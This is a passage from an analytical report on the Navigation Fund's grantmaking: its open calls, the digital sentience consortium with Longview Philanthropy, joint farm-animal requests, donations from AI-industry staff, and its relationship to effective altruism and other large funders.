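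The fund also said it would favor partnerships with established bodies such as scientific societies, data repositories or PubMed, the index of medical research. This makes sense for a tool that needs users, but it gives people with connections an advantage even in an open call. The winners do not seem to be public. The fund dropped open science within months, so it had little time to learn from the results.

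The other exception was the Bridge Grants, for climate experts leaving the US federal government. The fund also joined other funders in an open call for work on digital sentience.

In each case the fund would have struggled to know whom to invite. People who have just left government jobs may have no charity supporting them and no history with private donors. Useful AI tools for science could come from almost any laboratory, and few people had yet built careers studying digital sentience. Marks similarly said in late 2024 that he might try a few calls for proposals on farm animals, in areas where he saw a need but no existing project.

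These exceptions suggest that the fund accepts the case for open calls when it realizes it isn't familiar with the people in a field. But they were all aimed mainly at researchers and other experts, who tend to be practiced at writing proposals. Le's complaint is about community groups without connections, and those are more common in criminal justice, where the fund still relies on invitations.

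## Working with other large funders

The open call on digital sentience was a joint project, and another organization ran it on the Navigation Fund's behalf. The fund also tries to pay for things that large donors leave out, and it offers to advise those donors or give away their money for them.

### Shared calls and partnerships

In May 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and makes grants with their money, launched the Digital Sentience Consortium with the Navigation Fund and another grantmaker, Macroscopic Ventures. According to *Digital Minds in 2025*, it was the first large-scale funding call specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. Longview hosted the consortium, and applicants dealt with its program officer Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist. They could ask for three kinds of support:

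- Research fellowships of one or two years, mainly for people with a doctorate in a technical field. These paid $55,000 to $100,000 a year through a university, or $80,000 to $125,000 directly.
- Living stipends for people moving into the field. The examples in Longview Philanthropy's *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience* range from graduate students to diplomats.
- Grants for applied work, such as founding an organization, mentoring researchers or preparing for public debate about conscious AI.

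Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) described the small number of people working on the subject as the main bottleneck. The funders preferred applicants who approached it "sensibly" to advocates of a particular view. For all three kinds of support, they also preferred people who understood existential risk from AI. That risk is much more familiar within effective altruism than in most neuroscience departments, so the call was probably less open in practice than on paper.

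A proposal for applied work needed only two to five paragraphs, a budget and résumés. Applicants also had to explain what they would do without the money, which directly applies the Navigation Fund's own preference for projects that depend on its funding.

The consortium does not seem to have published a list of awards or what each funder contributed. After the call closed, Longview looked for donors to fund about $2.5 million of vetted but unfunded proposals, according to Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund*. The Navigation Fund could have covered all of them with 0.2 percent of its assets, so lack of money did not stop it. It may already have been preparing to hand this work to Astera.

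Longview Philanthropy ran a second round in 2026, with typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million for applied work. Its *Request for Proposals* for that year does not mention Astera or either of Longview's 2025 partners. The Navigation Fund helped start the program but seems to have had a direct role only in the first round.

The partnership on nuclear safety is harder to assess because the fund describes it in only one sentence on its grants page, which Granted AI reproduces, and gives no amounts. Longview Philanthropy took up nuclear grantmaking because the MacArthur Foundation was leaving the field. In 2018, MacArthur made 54 percent of the $51.9 million in nuclear security grants that one index tracked, according to Longview's announcement of its program. The Navigation Fund has not named a program officer for nuclear safety, so Longview probably chooses the grants, which would make this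 regranting with the Navigation Fund as the donor.

Longview also helped found a separate nuclear consortium, which chose twelve projects to receive a total of $5.44 million in its first round. Carnegie Corporation of New York lists Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens as the other founders. The Navigation Fund is not among them, so its money would have reached those projects only through Longview, if at all.

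In farm animal welfare, the Navigation Fund issued a joint *Request For Proposals* (2026) with Coefficient Giving and Mobius. The three funders offered up to $250,000 a year for two years to an organization that would start and mentor student groups at up to 11 American universities. They wanted universities that produce many future leaders, and argued that the animal movement had invested less in students over the past decade. One reader asked why they did not give the money to existing groups such as the New Roots Institute, which Jesse Marks had praised in 2024. But existing organizations could apply, and the funders described the new program as an addition to current ones.

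### What Coefficient Giving leaves out

Coefficient Giving's four priorities for farm animals are campaigns against the worst farm practices, research into humane technology, the growth of the movement worldwide, and advocacy for alternatives to meat, dairy and eggs. The Navigation Fund shares its interest in campaigns and movement building, but not in alternative proteins.

Coman-Hidy does not seem to share any doubts about that work. In a 2025 conversation excerpted in How I Learned to Love Shrimp's *2025 Highlights*, he said alternative proteins were "probably where the most exciting direct political advocacy is happening" in the United States. He meant efforts to win public funding for them, and he thought government investment was a good next step because it had driven so much technology in the past. As president of the fund, he was praising work that its own animal program had set aside,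 presumably for donors like Coefficient Giving to support.

On How I Learned to Love Shrimp, Marks described a finer division of labor where the two funders overlap. He looked for groups whose campaigns other funders might already support, then considered how to help those groups build long-term political and public influence. A charity with a Coefficient Giving grant could still be a good candidate, because the Navigation Fund might pay for something different. This division is harder for outsiders to verify than a difference in causes, because a charity can spend an unrestricted grant on the campaign that another donor already supports.

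The timing of the Navigation Fund's entry into criminal justice is consistent with filling a gap left by Coefficient Giving, once a large donor to the cause under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Criminal Justice Reform* lists 2021 grants of $1.5 million to the Working Families Organization and $1.2 million to the Texas Organizing Project. That November, Open Philanthropy turned the program into an independent organization, Just Impact, with $50 million in starting funds. The Navigation Fund opened two years later. It has not cited Open Philanthropy's departure as a reason for choosing the cause, and the $1.6 million it spent in 2023 could have replaced only a small part of Open Philanthropy's funding.

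The fund may also have filled a gap in digital minds. Coefficient Giving's main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. *Digital Minds in 2025* says that Good Ventures, as of the end of 2025, "appears now open" to supporting work on digital minds, which implies that it was not open before. The Navigation Fund made its gift to New York University in May 2024 and joined the consortium a year later. It was probably paying for work that one of the field's most obvious donors would not support, though it has not given that as its reason either.

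### Giving away other people's money

By February 2026 the Navigation Fund was offering advice, regranting and pooled funds to individual and institutional donors. It says pooled funds, which combine several donors' money, can spend quickly when something urgent comes up. Grantable reports that the criminal justice program is also open to pooled funding and advising.

The fund's work in Europe shows how it can draw in other donors. In 2024 it committed $7.8 million over two years to animal groups there, according to *EU Policy Portfolio*, a pitch to philanthropists. The pitch puts the further need at $5 million or more a year and suggests that a handful of donors giving $200,000 to $1 million each could transform the region. It lists Marks and Zoë Sigle of the donor network Farmed Animal Funders as contacts. The fund's own commitment gives other donors some assurance that it believes in the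 work. But if they follow its lead, Marks's judgment will influence much more money than his own budget.

New money from AI companies has made this offer more important. Donors with ties to the industry gave about $40 million to farm animal causes in the first seven months of 2026, according to Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's farm animal work (Fore, 2026, *A tech podcast inspired AI workers to donate $40 million*). Much of the momentum began with Bollard's appearance on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in August 2025. Patel then offered $250,000 to match donations. Other donors claimed the match in less than two days, and the campaign eventually raised $2.3 million.

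A network of large animal welfare donors, including the Navigation Fund and Coefficient Giving, estimated that four funds could make good use of another $120 million in 2026. The four are the Navigation Fund's animal program, Coefficient Giving's animal program, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and a fund at Animal Charity Evaluators.

The four funds had proposed a total of $185.4 million. The network deducted $21 million, partly for plans that would not interest the donors it had in mind, who were staff at the AI company Anthropic. It also deducted what seems to have been about $38 million for duplicated plans. That left $126.2 million if the funds could hire enough people to make the grants, and $30 million less if they could not. The network thought the funds had an 80 percent chance of hiring enough people, so it deducted a fifth of the $30 million and arrived at about $120 million.

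This is an informed estimate by people with an interest in the result. The analyst who made it disclosed also helping to manage the EA Animal Welfare Fund. The network published no breakdown by fund, but only 10 to 20 percent of the money would go to movement infrastructure and "people power", the work the Navigation Fund most wants to support. About half or more would go to expanding proven methods such as cage-free campaigns, partly because the new donors want results within a few years. To attract much of this money, the fund might have to become more like its peers.

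The Navigation Fund also faces strong competition. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. That is more than five times what the Navigation Fund gave from all sources in 2024. Coefficient Giving has nine people on its farm animal team, while the Navigation Fund names only Marks.

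The fund might be more useful as a steady donor. In *The AI Windfall* (2026), Bollard urges donors outside the AI industry to make longer-term commitments, because giving by AI staff may be unpredictable and could stop if AI stocks crash. The Navigation Fund already has its endowment and makes multi-year grants, so it could keep charities going through a bad year without raising money from anyone else.

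### Its place in effective altruism

Coman-Hidy does not appear to have said publicly whether the fund belongs to effective altruism. He did not mention the movement in the podcast excerpt, even though he used to choose grants for the EA Animal Welfare Fund. The Navigation Fund's partners are often close to the movement too. Coefficient Giving, for example, once gave $500,000 to the same nuclear program at Longview, according to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*.

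But many people in the movement were hardly aware of the fund. On effective altruism's main discussion site, a reader who had just discovered it asked why nobody promoted it more widely as a source of funding. Another agreed it seemed "surprisingly under-discussed". A funder that works by invitation has little reason to advertise. But its president's contacts were mostly in animal advocacy, so a newcomer working on AI or climate might never have heard of it.

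Criminal justice and climate are also unusual choices for effective altruists, who tend to look for causes with fewer donors, although Coefficient Giving has funded criminal justice too. The two funders differ more in how they choose causes. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient Giving looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable, while the Navigation Fund has not published a comparison of causes on criteria like these. The funders work more alike once they have chosen a cause, since Tuna also described hiring grantmakers with deep expertise and trusting their judgment.

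The fund is best described as adjacent to effective altruism. Its work on animals and digital sentience has drawn on the movement's people and partners, while its criminal justice and climate programs seem to have developed mostly outside it.

### Second opinions

A second large funder is most valuable to charities if it judges projects independently. Suppose two funders each mistakenly reject half the good projects they see. If their mistakes are independent, they will both reject a good project only a quarter of the time. If they always agree, they will both reject it half the time, and the second funder will add money without giving rejected projects another chance.

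Animal welfare funders talk often, share contacts and sometimes make decisions together. Coman-Hidy thought this helped explain why the movement had turned so quickly towards lobbying. He said that two years earlier it would have been much easier to raise money for promoting veganism to individuals than for a new policy project, but he was no longer sure that was true. He gave some of the credit to funders who had got involved in politics themselves. He said the field was small enough that "a dozen people talking about it and trying things out" could change the movement's direction. He was pleased with the change, though such a small group could also spread a mistake just as quickly.

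Funders can agree without groupthink. Bollard argued on How I Learned to Love Shrimp that most tactics in any social movement fail, and that it is very hard to find another as good as corporate campaigns. Funders might then back the same campaigns because few other tactics work. But he also said that most funders would lose interest if a charity admitted its project had only a 5 percent chance of a large success, and that funders, including Coefficient Giving, should be more comfortable with such bets. If they all share this caution, they will turn down the same long shots, even if they often discuss strategy.

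The Navigation Fund says it wants to take those risks, and it has the endowment to do so. Its joint calls make that harder when the partners have to agree on a winner. The student program saved applicants from writing separate proposals to three funders, but a group with an unusual plan had one chance to persuade them instead of three. The funders could keep the shared application form and still decide separately, so any one of them could back a proposal the others had turned down.
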